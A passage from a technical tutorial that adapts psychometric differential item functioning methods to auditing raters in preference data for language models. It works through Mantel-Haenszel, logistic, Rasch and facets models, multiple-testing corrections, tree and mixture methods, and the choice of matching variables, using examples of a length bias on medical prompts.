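The size of the difference in length also matters, because the outcome "chose the longer response" treats a response that is ten words longer the same as one that is three hundred words longer. Suppose a rater gives length a weight of 0.4 logits per hundred words on every kind of prompt. If the responses typically differ by 50 words on coding prompts and by 200 on medical prompts, the preference for the longer response is 0.2 logits on coding prompts and 0.8 on medical ones. This gap of 0.6 logits corresponds to a delta of 1.4, even though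 the rater gives length the same weight on both. To test whether the weight changes, we can replace the constant preference with a term for the length difference and let that term interact with prompt type.

### A bias that changes direction

Consider a rater who finds it harder to judge quality on medical prompts.

| The longer response is | Coding: chose longer | Medical: chose longer | Odds ratio |
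|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 20 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.46 |
| About as good | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Better | 80 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 2.15 |

On medical prompts, the rater chooses the longer response too often when it is worse and too rarely when it is better. The two errors are equal in size, so the differences A − E (−7.5, 0 and +7.5) sum to zero. The common odds ratio is therefore exactly 1, delta is 0, and the Mantel-Haenszel chi-square test does not detect the bias.

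The logistic test also detects no uniform DIF, but adding the interaction gives G² = 11.4 (p < 0.001). The rater's sensitivity is 1.39 logits per stratum on coding prompts and 0.62 on medical prompts, so β₃ is −0.77.

The effects are unlikely to cancel exactly in practice, and partial cancellation is worse because it is misleading. If the lowest stratum contained 300 judgments of each type instead of 100, with the same rates, delta would be +0.66, and an analyst might conclude that the rater favours length slightly more on medical prompts. If the highest stratum contained the 300 instead, delta would be −0.66 and the analyst might conclude the opposite, so the sign would depend on which pairs happened to be in the dataset.

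Rogers and Swaminathan (1993), in *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures*, found in simulations that logistic regression was as powerful as the Mantel-Haenszel test for uniform DIF and more powerful for non-uniform DIF. An analyst who prefers tables can add the Breslow-Day trend test, which detects odds ratios that rise or fall steadily across the strata. In the example above, this test gives a chi-square of about 11.3, close to the logistic result. Penfield (2003), in *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity*, combined it with the Mantel-Haenszel test in one decision rule and reported good error rates and power across varied simulated conditions.

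A lack of medical knowledge would plausibly cause non-uniform DIF, so the interaction deserves at least as much attention as the main effect. But the logistic model assumes that the logit is linear in quality. If the logit levels off for large quality gaps, and medical pairs have larger gaps than coding pairs, this curvature alone may appear as an interaction. Adding a squared term for quality is an easy way to check.

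### Effect sizes and their competing cut-offs

With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes significant, so analysts also want a measure of size. The common one for logistic DIF is the increase in Nagelkerke's R² from one model to the next. This pseudo-R² measures how much better a model predicts the choices than a model without any predictors, on a scale from 0 to 1. If L₀ is the likelihood of the model without predictors and n is the number of judgments,

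R² = [1 − (L₀/L)^(2/n)] / [1 − L₀^(2/n)]

There are two well-known sets of boundaries, and they are far apart:

| Increase in R² | Jodoin and Gierl (2001) | Zumbo and Thomas (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.035 | Negligible | Negligible |
| 0.035 to 0.070 | Moderate | Negligible |
| 0.070 to 0.13 | Large | Negligible |
| 0.13 to 0.26 | Large | Moderate |
| Above 0.26 | Large | Large |

Software developed at ETS uses the stricter boundaries by default. Fu and Monfils (2016) report in *LRDIF_ES*, the memorandum describing the software, that Jodoin and Gierl considered these boundaries consistent with the ETS categories for Mantel-Haenszel. The two classifications disagree for our first rater. Adding prompt type raises R² from 0.298 to 0.314, an increase of 0.017, which is negligible by either set of R² boundaries, but delta puts the rater in category B. With the same strata and sample sizes,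 the rater's preference for length would have to change by about 0.86 logits, a delta of 2.0, for the increase to reach 0.035. That delta is well past the size required for category C. The increase in the crossing example, 0.022, also counts as negligible, although that rater had lost more than half of their sensitivity to quality.

R² is a particularly poor measure when one prompt type is rare. It reflects how much prompt type helps to predict all the choices in the dataset, so a shift that affects few of them can't raise it much. If only one judgment in twenty concerned a medical prompt, the same shift of 0.59 logits would raise R² by roughly 0.003. The shift would still matter to someone who receives medical advice from a model trained on these judgments. The coefficients β₂ and β₃, with their confidence intervals, are better figures to report because they describe the rater's behaviour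 on the prompts in question.

### Ordered ratings

Graded preferences, like choices, need a direction. The analyst first reverses the sign where necessary so that a high grade always means a strong preference for the longer response.

Mantel extended the chi-square to ordered ratings in 1963. In each stratum, let F be the sum of the ratings in the focal group. If prompt type makes no difference, we expect F to equal the number of focal ratings times the mean of all ratings in the stratum. With n(R) reference ratings, n(F) focal ratings, n in total, and s² as the variance of all ratings in the stratum,

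χ² = (ΣF − ΣE)² / ΣV, where V = n(R) × n(F) × s² / n

The Winsteps page omits the correction of ½ for ordered ratings.

*DIF in Polytomous Items* (Linacre, 1996) reproduces a small example dataset from a paper by Zwick and Thayer. It covers one item with three score categories, and the examinees are divided into two strata.

| Stratum and group | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
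| Low performers, reference | 13 | 5 | 7 | 1.76 |
| Low performers, focal | 5 | 14 | 4 | 1.96 |
| High performers, reference | 28 | 54 | 98 | 2.39 |
| High performers, focal | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2.69 |

The focal scores add up to 45 in the lower stratum, against an expected 42.6, and to 35 in the upper stratum, against 31.3. The total excess is 6.0 points and the variance is 13.7, so χ² is about 2.6, which is not significant. Averaging the differences in mean score, weighted by the number of focal ratings in each stratum, gives 0.24 points on the three-point scale. This is the standardized mean difference, one of the three descriptive measures that Zwick, Thayer and Mazzeo (1997) evaluated for ordered scores in *Describing and Categorizing DIF in Polytomous Items*. Linacre's own analysis with a Rasch program estimated the difference at 0.34 logits, with a standard error of 0.24. In every analysis,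 the focal group scored higher than expected, but chance could explain the difference. A clearer result was unlikely with only 36 focal ratings.

The logistic model extends to ordered ratings too, and Zumbo (1999), in *A Handbook on the Theory and Methods of Differential Item Functioning (DIF)*, presents it as a single framework for both kinds of data. Instead of the probability of one outcome, it predicts the probability that the rating Y exceeds each possible value j:

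logit P(Y > j) = c(j) + β₁x + β₂g + β₃xg

Each boundary between grades has its own intercept c(j), but the other coefficients are the same at every boundary. The nested tests work as before. Fu and Monfils found no established rule for classifying effect sizes in this model and suggested using empirical data to set one. For the table-based methods, the help page *What is the information in the DIF analysis output?* lists categories AA, BB and CC for ordered scores. These categories are based on a standardized difference in scores instead of an odds ratio.

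Assuming the same coefficients at every boundary can hide a difference in how raters use the scale. For example, a rater in a single stratum might say "shorter is better", "about equal" or "longer is better" for 30, 40 and 30 of 100 coding pairs, and for 20, 60 and 20 of 100 medical pairs. The mean grade is the same for both, so Mantel's test statistic is exactly zero. However, the odds ratio is 0.58 at the lower boundary and 1.71 at the upper boundary. The rater chooses "about equal" more often on medical pairs, which produces opposite effects at the two boundaries that cancel in the mean.

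In *An NCME Instructional Module on Using Differential Step Functioning*, Penfield, Gattamorta and Childs recommend examining each step separately because a single index for the item cannot show which score levels cause the DIF. An analyst can run an ordinary Mantel-Haenszel test at each step. This would be one way to check for hedging in the multilingual subset of HelpSteer3-Preference.

### Errors clustered by prompt and rater

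All the tests so far treat judgments as independent. Examinees in a school test are roughly independent, apart from sharing classrooms, but preference datasets often contain several pairs of responses to the same prompt, or the same pair in both orders. If something about one medical question makes the rater favour long answers, it will affect every pair for that question.

A standard approximation shows how much this matters. If each prompt supplies m judgments and the correlation between judgments of the same prompt is ρ after allowing for quality, the variance grows by a factor of

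1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose the 300 judgments of each type in the first example came from 60 prompts with five pairs each. With a correlation of 0.2 the factor is 1.8, and the chi-square falls from 9.0 to about 5.0, which is still significant at the 5% level. With a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 3, the chi-square falls to 3.0, and the rater moves from category B to category A. The correlation doesn't change the estimate of delta, which is 1.39 in every case.

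Each prompt belongs to only one type, so the number of prompts limits what we can learn about the difference between types. If a language model judges the same medical pair ten times, we get a better estimate of its behaviour on that pair but learn little about its behaviour on medical prompts in general. A developer with a fixed budget should usually add more prompts rather than collect more judgments per prompt.

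The simplest way to correct the tests is to resample whole prompts within each prompt type many times, recalculate α each time, and use the spread of the results as the standard error. For logistic regression, most statistics packages offer cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for correlation within prompts. AIR's *Generalized Mantel Haenszel Chi Square* documents a version of the table-based test that accounts for the sampling design and converts the chi-square to an F-statistic.

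If we pool the judgments of many raters to study the average effect of prompt type, the judgments of each rater are correlated as well. Here it is more informative to model the clusters. For rater j and prompt i,

logit P(chose the longer) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂g + β₃xg + u(i) + v(j) + w(j)g

where u(i) is the effect of the prompt, v(j) is the rater's general departure from the average preference for length, and w(j) is the rater's further departure on medical prompts. All three are random effects, which the model assumes to come from normal distributions centred on zero.

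Leaving out the last term, w(j), can make an average effect look much more certain than it is. Suppose two of five raters strongly favour longer responses on medical prompts and the other three do not. With thousands of judgments, a model without w(j) would give a precise estimate of the average bias, but another panel of five might show none. In this model, a single rater's DRF is β₂ + w(j). Five raters are too few to estimate the spread of w(j) with any accuracy, so it is better to report each rater separately.

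### Testing many raters on many prompt types

An audit of 20 raters that compares coding with nine other prompt types involves 180 tests for uniform DIF. If none of the raters had any DRF, about nine of these tests would still be significant at the 5% level. Testing companies have the same problem when they check large numbers of questions for DIF. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing company ACT, concludes that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags could be false, and that a stricter threshold would also remove some of the true ones.

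The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 180 tests the threshold becomes p < 0.00028, which requires a chi-square of about 13.2. Our first rater's chi-square of 9.0 would no longer be significant. The correction keeps the chance of any false flag below 5%. That limit is sensible if a flag means dismissing an annotator, but stricter than necessary if a flag only means that someone will read a sample of the judgments.

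For screening, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is usually a better choice. It limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and flags the tests up to that rank. In the audit of 180 tests, the procedure would flag our first rater's test, with its p-value of 0.0027, if at least nine other tests had p-values no larger than that.

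Eight of Briggs's 31 mathematics questions have Mantel-Haenszel p-values below 0.05, when we would expect one or two by chance. Two remain significant after the Bonferroni correction, and four after the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Three of these four are the only questions with a delta above 1.0. The fourth has a delta of 0.85, so it stays in category A despite being significant.

Because the analyst compares every prompt type with the same reference type, a rater who happens to choose unusually few long responses in the coding sample will appear to favour length on all nine other types. One remedy is to start with a single test per rater. The analyst gives each of the nine types its own β₂ and tests all nine coefficients together, with a 5% threshold of 16.9. The audit then needs only 20 tests at the first stage, and the analyst compares individual prompt types only for the raters who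 fail. The joint test has less power to detect a rater who is biased on just one prompt type, because it also includes eight coefficients that are zero. If developers already suspect a particular combination, such as length on medical prompts, they can name it before looking at the data and test it separately at the ordinary threshold.

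## Item response models of raters

Item response models estimate response quality and rater severity together, so they don't need the existing estimate of quality that Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression require. The examples below mostly use ratings of single responses, because a rater's severity cancels out when they choose between two responses.

### The many-facet Rasch model, term by term

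The model describes each step up the rating scale. When rater j scores response n on criterion i,

ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = q(n) − b(i) − s(j) − τ(k)

The left side is the log-odds of giving score k instead of k − 1. On the right, q(n) is again the response's quality and s(j) is the rater's severity. The difficulty b(i) is higher for criteria on which high scores are harder to earn. For example, high scores may be harder to earn for originality than for relevance. The threshold τ(k) is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k.

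For example, suppose a scale has the scores 0 (poor), 1 (acceptable) and 2 (good), with thresholds at −1 and +1, and the criterion has a difficulty of 0. A rater with a severity of 0 would rate a response of quality 1 "poor" 6% of the time, "acceptable" 47% and "good" 47%. A rater one logit more severe would rate the same response "poor" 21% of the time and "good" 21%.

Thresholds should rise along the scale. If the second lies below the first, "acceptable" is never the most likely score at any level of quality. Sachdeva and Boudol treat disordered thresholds as a fault in the scale and suggest merging neighbouring scores.

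Only differences between the terms affect the predictions, so the analyst must also fix the zero points. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* does this by constraining the difficulties and thresholds to sum to zero and assuming that ability is normally distributed.

### Adding the prompt type

To look for DRF, we add the rater's extra severity on prompts of type t:

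ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = q(n) − b(i) − s(j) − d(j, t) − τ(k)

In a Rasch model, the best-fitting severity is the one at which the rater's expected total score equals the actual total. The software estimates the interaction d(j, medical) in the same way, holding the other estimates fixed and adjusting it until the rater's expected total on medical prompts equals the actual total on those prompts.

Engelhard (2008), in *Differential Rater Functioning*, describes a rater from an American literature exam, Rater 108, who gave boys' essays an average of 5.33 when the model predicted 4.56, and girls' essays 4.83 when it predicted 5.13. The difference in severity was significant (z = 2.39). The rater's overall fit statistics were both 1.1, close to the expected 1.0, so a routine check would not have flagged the rater. But the result is based on only 9 boys' and 23 girls' essays, and 10 of the girls'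 essays did not score below expectation. Engelhard therefore advises examining the individual discrepancies before adjusting scores.

### Three ways to test the interaction

Suppose a rater accepts or rejects 200 responses of each prompt type, and we already know their quality.

| Quality of the response | Accepted, coding prompts | Accepted, medical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
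| 1 | 73 of 100 | 62 of 100 |

One approach is to estimate the rater's overall severity, which is 0.25 here, and then test each interaction term against zero. The terms are +0.25 for medical prompts and −0.25 for coding prompts, each with a standard error of about 0.15. Neither is significant (|z| = 1.7), because each term compares one prompt type with an average that includes it, and so measures only half the gap between the two types. If medical prompts made up one twentieth of the data, the average would be close to the coding value, and the medical term would measure nearly the whole gap.

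We can instead estimate a separate severity for each prompt type and compare the two with a Wald test:

z = [s(medical) − s(coding)] / √[SE(medical)² + SE(coding)²]

The severities are 0.50 and 0.00, so z is 2.4 and p is about 0.02. The result is the same if the interaction for coding prompts is set to zero, so that the medical term measures the whole difference.

The likelihood-ratio test compares a model that gives this rater one severity with a model that gives the rater two. Here G² is 5.7, which is above the 5% threshold of 3.84 and almost the same as the square of the Wald z. The test requires fitting both models, but it is safer than the Wald test when a rater accepts or rejects nearly everything, for the reason given earlier for logistic regression.

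Sachdeva and Boudol used separate severities to test whether reversing the question order changed a model's ratings. They used interaction terms to compare ratings of comments about 14 identity groups. With that many groups, a joint test, either Wald or likelihood-ratio, should come before comparisons of individual groups.

All three calculations treat the quality of each response as known. This was reasonable in the question-order test, where each of the 70 comments had more than 200 human annotations. With only a few annotators per response, standard errors that ignore the uncertainty in quality will be too small.

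### What half a logit means

An interaction of 0.5 logits corresponds to an odds ratio of e^0.5, or 1.65. The odds that the rater accepts a response are 1.65 times as high on coding prompts as on medical prompts of the same quality. The change in probability depends on the starting point:

| Accepted, coding prompts | Accepted, medical prompts of equal quality |
|---|---|
| 90% | 85% |
| 73% | 62% |
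| 50% | 38% |
| 20% | 13% |

On the three-point scale above, the chance that a response of quality 1 receives "good" falls from 47% to 33%, and its average score falls from 1.40 to 1.21. In ETS units, the effect is a delta of about 1.2, which is in the range for category B. If a developer used this rater to decide which answers users may see, the rater would reject about 110 more answers per 1,000 medical answers of quality 1 than per 1,000 equally good coding answers.

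### The dispute over discrimination

The Rasch model assumes that all raters respond equally sharply to quality. A discrimination parameter relaxes this assumption by letting the steepness a of the acceptance curve vary by rater and prompt type:

logit P(rater j accepts response n) = a(j, t) × [q(n) − s(j, t)]

This lets the model detect non-uniform DRF. *Rater-Mediated Domain Response Functions* contrasts a "Rasch rater" with a "Birnbaum rater", who has a discrimination parameter and a lower limit that represents reluctance to give low ratings. A rater with a lower limit of 0.2 accepts one in five of even the poorest responses.

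Rasch practitioners reject these extra parameters because they want measurements that do not depend on who did the rating. Eckes explains the principle in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009). When data fit a Rasch model, an examinee's measure is the same whichever raters or tasks the analyst uses, and the total score contains all the information needed to estimate it. If discrimination is unequal, neither property holds. If two raters' curves cross, as they do in Briggs's example, one rater is harsher on poor responses and more lenient on good ones, so neither is clearly harsher overall. On this view, poor fit is a reason to retrain the rater or revise the scale rather than change the model until it fits, which would hide the problem.

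A discrimination parameter is useful because raters differ in discrimination, and leaving it out can make that difference look like DRF. Suppose a rater has a discrimination of 1.5 and a severity of 0 on every kind of prompt, and that the coding responses have a quality of 0.5 and the medical responses −0.5. A Rasch model that fixes discrimination at 1 estimates the rater's severity as −0.25 on coding prompts and +0.25 on medical prompts. The estimates show half a logit of DRF, even though the rater is equally severe on both kinds of prompt.

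In *DIF detection*, Schulz (1990) reports a comparison on real test data that generally favoured the Rasch method. When groups differed in achievement, however, highly discriminating items falsely appeared to favour the high achievers and poorly discriminating items the low achievers. Schulz recommends selecting samples with similar achievement before testing for DIF. For preference data, this would mean choosing coding and medical responses with similar distributions of quality.

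The Rasch argument is strongest in examinations, where a candidate's grade should not depend on which rater marked the paper. But a developer checking raters needs to know whether a rater can tell good medical answers from bad ones, so it makes sense to estimate discrimination, which measures this. Discrimination is harder to estimate precisely than severity. In the example with 200 responses of each type, the difference in discrimination has a standard error of about 0.42, against 0.21 for the difference in severity. If a rater's discrimination is 1 on coding prompts, it would have to fall to about 0.2 on medical prompts before the change became significant. A sample with a wider range of quality would make the estimate more precise, because the responses in the example all lie within one logit of each other.

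### Severity and use of the middle of the scale

Raters can also differ in how readily they give middling scores, a tendency that testing specialists call centrality. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, measure it with a weight, ω, that stretches or shrinks a rater's thresholds:

ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = q(n) − b(i) − s(j) − ω(j) × τ(k)

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary model. A weight above 1 moves the thresholds apart, so the rater uses the middle scores more, while a weight below 1 leads the rater to use the extremes more.

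In *Detecting Differential Rater Functioning in Severity and Centrality*, Jin and Eckes (2021) proposed a "dual DRF" model in which a rater's severity and centrality can both depend on the group. For preference data, we would replace s(j) with s(j, t) and ω(j) with ω(j, t). The table shows why estimating both is useful. It gives average scores on the three-point scale for a rater whose behavior may change on medical prompts in one of two ways.

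| Rater's behaviour | Average score at quality +1 | Average score at quality −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as on coding prompts | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Harsher by 0.5 logits | 1.21 | 0.43 |
| Same severity, but ω = 2 | 1.22 | 0.78 |

If most of the medical responses are good, a model with only a severity term would make the cautious rater look harsh. Cautious and harsh raters differ clearly on poor responses, which the cautious rater scores higher than before.

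In two simulation studies, Jin and Eckes found that dual DRF made measurement worse, and that their model could reliably detect and correct for it. A weight of this kind would also suit graded preferences, since their rating scales also have a middle.

Jin and Eckes (2022) describe a simpler check, the correlation between a rater's expected scores and the residuals (actual minus expected scores). A negative correlation suggests centrality, because the rater scores good work too low and poor work too high. In their simulations, this correlation ranked raters well by centrality, while the commonly used infit statistic was inconsistent and sometimes misleading. An analyst could calculate the correlation separately for each prompt type.

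### When the models agree with Mantel-Haenszel

For accept-or-reject data, the Rasch and Mantel-Haenszel methods can estimate the same quantity. Linacre and Wright (1987), in *Item Bias*, show this in a few lines. At quality q, the log-odds that a rater accepts a response are q − s(coding) for a coding prompt and q − s(medical) for a medical prompt. Subtracting one from the other removes q:

ln(α) = s(medical) − s(coding)

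For the rater with 200 responses of each type, ln(α) from the Mantel-Haenszel tables is 0.50, the same as the difference between the two Rasch severities.

Linacre and Wright argue that the Rasch estimate is better because it uses every response and needs no strata. Their further claim, that anyone who rejects the Rasch model for an item must also reject the assumptions of Mantel-Haenszel, is too strong. Mantel-Haenszel needs the odds ratio to be the same in every stratum, and a rater with a discrimination of 1.5 on both prompt types can meet that condition without fitting the Rasch model. With a sound outside estimate of quality, Mantel-Haenszel would correctly find no DRF in the example where the Rasch model found half a logit.

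Without an outside estimate, Mantel-Haenszel loses this advantage. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, considers matching on the total test score. If all items fit the Rasch model and none has DIF, Mantel-Haenszel shows no DIF, provided that the total includes the studied item. This does not hold for items in general, even if the chance of success always rises with ability. When one group is more able, items without DIF will appear to have it, some favouring the more able group and some the other. If the analyst leaves the studied item out of the total, every item appears to favour the more able group. By analogy, if the coding responses were better than the medical ones, matching on a panel's total score could make unbiased raters appear to have DRF.

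In Schulz's data, the two methods' DIF estimates correlated at 0.99 when the groups had similar achievement, but at 0.81 when achievement differed. With 100 students per group instead of 1,000, the Rasch method still detected differences between male and female students, but Mantel-Haenszel no longer did. Wright, a leading advocate of Rasch measurement, co-wrote both the 1987 memorandum and the study behind Schulz's report, so confirmation from researchers outside that tradition would be valuable.

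### Ratings from incomplete panels

In most preference datasets, each rater judges only some of the responses. A response's average score therefore depends on who rated it, which is a problem for methods that match on average scores. On the three-point scale, a response of quality 1 averages 1.40 from raters with a severity of 0 and 1.00 from raters who are one logit harsher. A facets model corrects for differences in severity as it estimates quality, so it can compare responses that different raters judged.

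The correction only works if shared responses link the raters. Otherwise no model can separate rater harshness from poor responses. *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues) adds that the data must fit the model well, and recommends checking both conditions before interpreting the estimates. *Detecting Rater Biases in Sparse Rater-Mediated Assessment Networks* (Wind and Ge, 2021) describes incomplete designs as a challenge for detecting DRF, even when there are enough links. As with choices, the ratings cannot reveal a bias that all the raters share, even if every rater scores every response.

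### Trees for prompt types that nobody named

The methods described so far require the analyst to choose the prompt types, but a rater's behaviour may depend on something else, such as whether the user sounds upset. Tree methods look for such differences by repeatedly splitting the data on recorded features.

A Rasch tree splits respondents where the item difficulties, taken together, differ most. Tutz and Berger (2018), in *Item focussed Trees for the Identification of Items in Differential Item Functioning*, applied one to a general knowledge quiz from the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, with 45 questions and 1,075 students. The tree divided the students into four groups by gender and by how often they read the magazine's website, but it did not identify the questions responsible. Their method, which grows a separate tree for each item, found DIF in 21 questions. For example, women found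 it easier to recognise a blackbird, while men found it easier to recognise the head of Mercedes-Benz, especially if they read the website most often.

If we treat raters as items, a Rasch tree would find kinds of prompt on which the severities of raters in a panel change relative to each other. An item-focussed tree would find the kinds of prompt on which a particular rater's severity changes, which is usually more useful.

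Bradley-Terry trees, the equivalent for choices, normally divide people into groups that rank the same options differently. They don't transfer directly to prompt types, because the responses being compared differ on each side of a split. An analyst could instead hold the quality estimates fixed and let the tree split on the rater's preference for length.

### One split, step by step

*Detection of Uniform and Non-Uniform Differential Item Functioning by Item Focussed Trees* (Berger and Tutz, 2015) builds trees from logistic regressions, so its procedure suits choices between a longer and a shorter response. Suppose we have 600 choices by one rater and four recorded features of the prompts. We start with a logistic model containing only the quality gap and the intercept β₀, which is the rater's preference for length.

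For each feature, we try every possible cut. Each time we refit the model with one β₀ below the cut and another above it, and calculate the likelihood-ratio statistic. We might get these results:

| Feature of the prompt | Best cut | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | More than 85 | 7.9 |
| Number of first-person words ("I", "my") | More than 3 | 14.2 |
| Earlier turns in the conversation | More than 1 | 3.1 |
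| Contains code | Yes or no | 5.6 |

The best candidate is the number of first-person words. An ordinary chi-square test would give p = 0.0002, but it doesn't account for how many cuts we tried. To correct for this, we shuffle the first-person counts among the prompts 1,000 times and search for the best cut again after each shuffle. If two shuffles produce a statistic at least as large as the observed 14.2, p is about 0.002. This is below the threshold of 0.0125 (0.05 divided by the four features), so we accept the split.

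We then repeat the search within each of the two groups and stop when no further split is significant or the groups become too small. *Item-Focussed Trees for the Detection of Differential Item Functioning in Partial Credit Models* (Bollmann, Berger and Tutz, 2018) extends the method to ordered ratings and requires at least 30 observations in each group.

In this example, the rater's preference for length changes when users write about themselves. Such prompts might include medical, legal and relationship questions, which a dataset's labels would put in separate categories.

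### The risk of overfitting

The shuffling limits false alarms for each rater, but false alarms still add up over a large panel, as in the ordinary tests. The estimated effect is also likely to be too large, because we chose the cut that made the difference look largest. The safest remedy is to grow the tree on half of the prompts and test the resulting group on the other half with an ordinary logistic regression.

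With 1,000 shuffles, p-values come in steps of 0.001, so an analyst with more than 50 features needs more shuffles to apply the threshold properly. A language model could easily extract that many features from the text. When several pairs of responses share a prompt, the analyst should shuffle whole prompts rather than individual pairs.

A tree can also reveal errors in the quality estimates. If those estimates are too low for long answers to personal questions, every rater will seem to favour length on those questions. When many raters' trees split at the same place, the analyst should check the quality estimates before concluding that the raters are biased.

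### Mixture models

Trees can only split on recorded features, whereas mixture models infer the groups from the pattern of ratings alone. Jin and Wang (2017), in *Assessment of differential rater functioning in latent classes with new mixture facets models*, developed a mixture model for DRF in which each piece of work belongs to an unknown class and raters' severities may differ between classes. In their simulations, the model recovered its parameters fairly well, and better with more data.

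Wallin, Chen and Moustaki (2024), in *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items*, also drop the assumption that the analyst knows which items are free of DIF. Their model gives each item a DIF effect in each class and adds a penalty proportional to the total size of these effects, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The method assumes that most items are free of DIF. They tested the model on a university exam in which some students had run out of time. It identified the rushed students and the affected questions without labels for either, and its results were consistent with an earlier study that had needed a second version of the exam.

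The main obstacle with preference data is that each response has few ratings. The model can identify a class only from a combination of ratings, for example when two usually lenient raters are harsh on the same response and the others are not. Three to five ratings provide little evidence of this kind, and a single rater's verdicts almost none. The model can also produce a spurious class if quality does not follow the normal distribution it assumes within each class. The classes are also unlabelled, so someone has to read the responses in each one to find out what they have in common.

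## Matching scores and anchors

All of these methods compare a rater's verdicts on responses of equal quality, so the result depends on how the analyst decides which responses are equally good. Suppose a rater chooses the longer response in 50% of coding pairs and 69% of medical pairs. In the coding pairs, the two responses are equally accurate and thorough. In the medical pairs, they are equally accurate but the longer one is more thorough, which makes it 0.8 logits better if thoroughness counts as quality. Two analysts could then reach different results without either making a statistical mistake. One who matches pairs on accuracy alone will find 0.8 logits of DRF, a delta of about 1.9. One who matches on both accuracy and thoroughness will find none, because a fair rater would also choose a response that is 0.8 logits better 69% of the time.

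Tests that measure several skills raise the same difficulty. *Test fairness* (Camilli, 2006) summarises work by Roussos and Stout, who found that a fair item can fail a DIF test if the matching score mixes several skills. Matching examinees on each skill separately may make the DIF disappear. Camilli replies that if a single score decides an examinee's outcome, the best matching score is the one most faithful to what the test is meant to measure. On that view, a developer who trains a model on overall preferences should match on overall quality, and should decide whether thoroughness is part of quality before looking at the results.

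### Sources of a matching variable

The other raters' verdicts are the easiest source of a matching score, because the dataset already contains them. But the average of a few verdicts is noisy, and it includes any bias the raters share. The analyst also has to decide whether to count the verdict of the rater under test. In a panel of three, including it adds a third of that rater's bias to the estimate of quality, but leaving it out makes the estimate noisier.

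A reward model can score every response, including those that only one person judged. But its scores reflect the biases of the raters who supplied its training data. If those raters favoured long medical answers, matching on the scores would make a rater with the same preference look fair and a rater without it look biased against length. Developers also usually train reward models on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change those comparisons. The scores can therefore measure the difference between two responses to the same prompt, but they aren't a firm basis for judging whether a poem and a program are equally good.

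An expert panel is more credible where judging quality takes knowledge that ordinary raters lack. But experts are expensive, so the panel is usually small, and they may favor confident or well-formatted answers too. Strictness may also differ between fields, since doctors would score the medical responses and programmers the code. If the doctors are stricter by 0.5 logits, a medical response is 0.5 logits better than a program with the same expert score, and every fair rater would appear 0.5 logits too lenient on medical prompts. This problem doesn't arise if the experts choose between two responses to the same prompt instead of scoring each one, because their severity cancels.

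For some prompts, a program or a reference work can check the answer. The result does not depend on the response's length or warmth, but it measures only correctness and sorts responses into two strata, right and wrong. If wrong medical answers are usually close to right while wrong programs usually fail completely, a fair rater will accept more of the wrong medical answers and look lenient on medical prompts. Unit tests and answer keys also contain mistakes, and a request for a poem or comfort has no answer to check.

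Finally, the analyst can build pairs with a known difference, for example by adding a factual error to one copy of a response. The analyst then knows which response is better, but not by how much. A wrong drug dose and a misplaced loop boundary are each one error, but they may not lower quality by the same number of logits. Pairs of equal quality avoid this problem because a gap of zero is the same on every scale. Soumik's markdown and prose pairs were of this kind, although their gap is zero only if readability does not count as part of quality. Edited responses may also read unnaturally, and raters may treat them differently from ordinary ones.

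### Unreliable estimates and regression to the mean

Even an estimate without any bias can produce false DRF if it is noisy. Let x be the estimate, q the real quality and m(t) the average quality of responses to prompts of type t. The reliability of the estimate, ρ, is the share of the variation in x that comes from real differences in quality. If the errors are random and the relationship is linear, the average quality of the responses with estimate x is

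average q = m(t) + ρ × [x − m(t)]

An unusually high estimate is partly luck, so the real quality behind it tends to lie closer to the average. This is regression to the mean. Coding and medical responses regress to different means if their average quality differs, so responses with the same estimate differ in real quality by

(1 − ρ) × [m(coding) − m(medical)]

Suppose coding responses have an average quality of 1 and medical responses an average of 0, and the quality estimates have a reliability of 0.6. Among responses with an estimated quality of 0.5, the coding responses have an average true quality of 0.7 and the medical ones 0.3. A fair rater accepts about 66% of these coding responses and 57% of the medical ones. An analyst who believes the two sets are equally good would conclude that the rater is harsher on medical prompts by about 0.4 logits. Zwick warns about leaving the studied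 item out of the total score for the same reason, since the remaining items measure ability imperfectly.

A larger matching panel reduces the error. If a single rater's verdicts have a reliability of 0.4, the standard Spearman-Brown formula gives the following values for the average of several raters:

| Raters in the matching panel | Reliability | False shift in severity per logit of real difference in quality |
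|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

Collecting more verdicts from the rater under test does not help. The false shift stays the same size and becomes more significant.

Camilli explains how SIBTEST, a DIF method by Shealy and Stout, corrects for this. It uses the formula above to estimate the true score behind each observed score in each group, then adjusts the results to compare examinees with equal estimated true scores. In our example, a coding response with an estimate of 0.5 has an expected quality of 0.7, and a medical response needs an estimate of about 1.2 to match it. The correction depends on the average quality of responses to each prompt type. If the matching panel as a whole is too harsh on medical responses, the formula shifts their estimates towards an average that is too low.

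Item response models account for the noise when estimating quality, but the analyst should give each prompt type its own average. Using one average for all responses would pull the estimates for both types towards the same value and understate the real difference between them.

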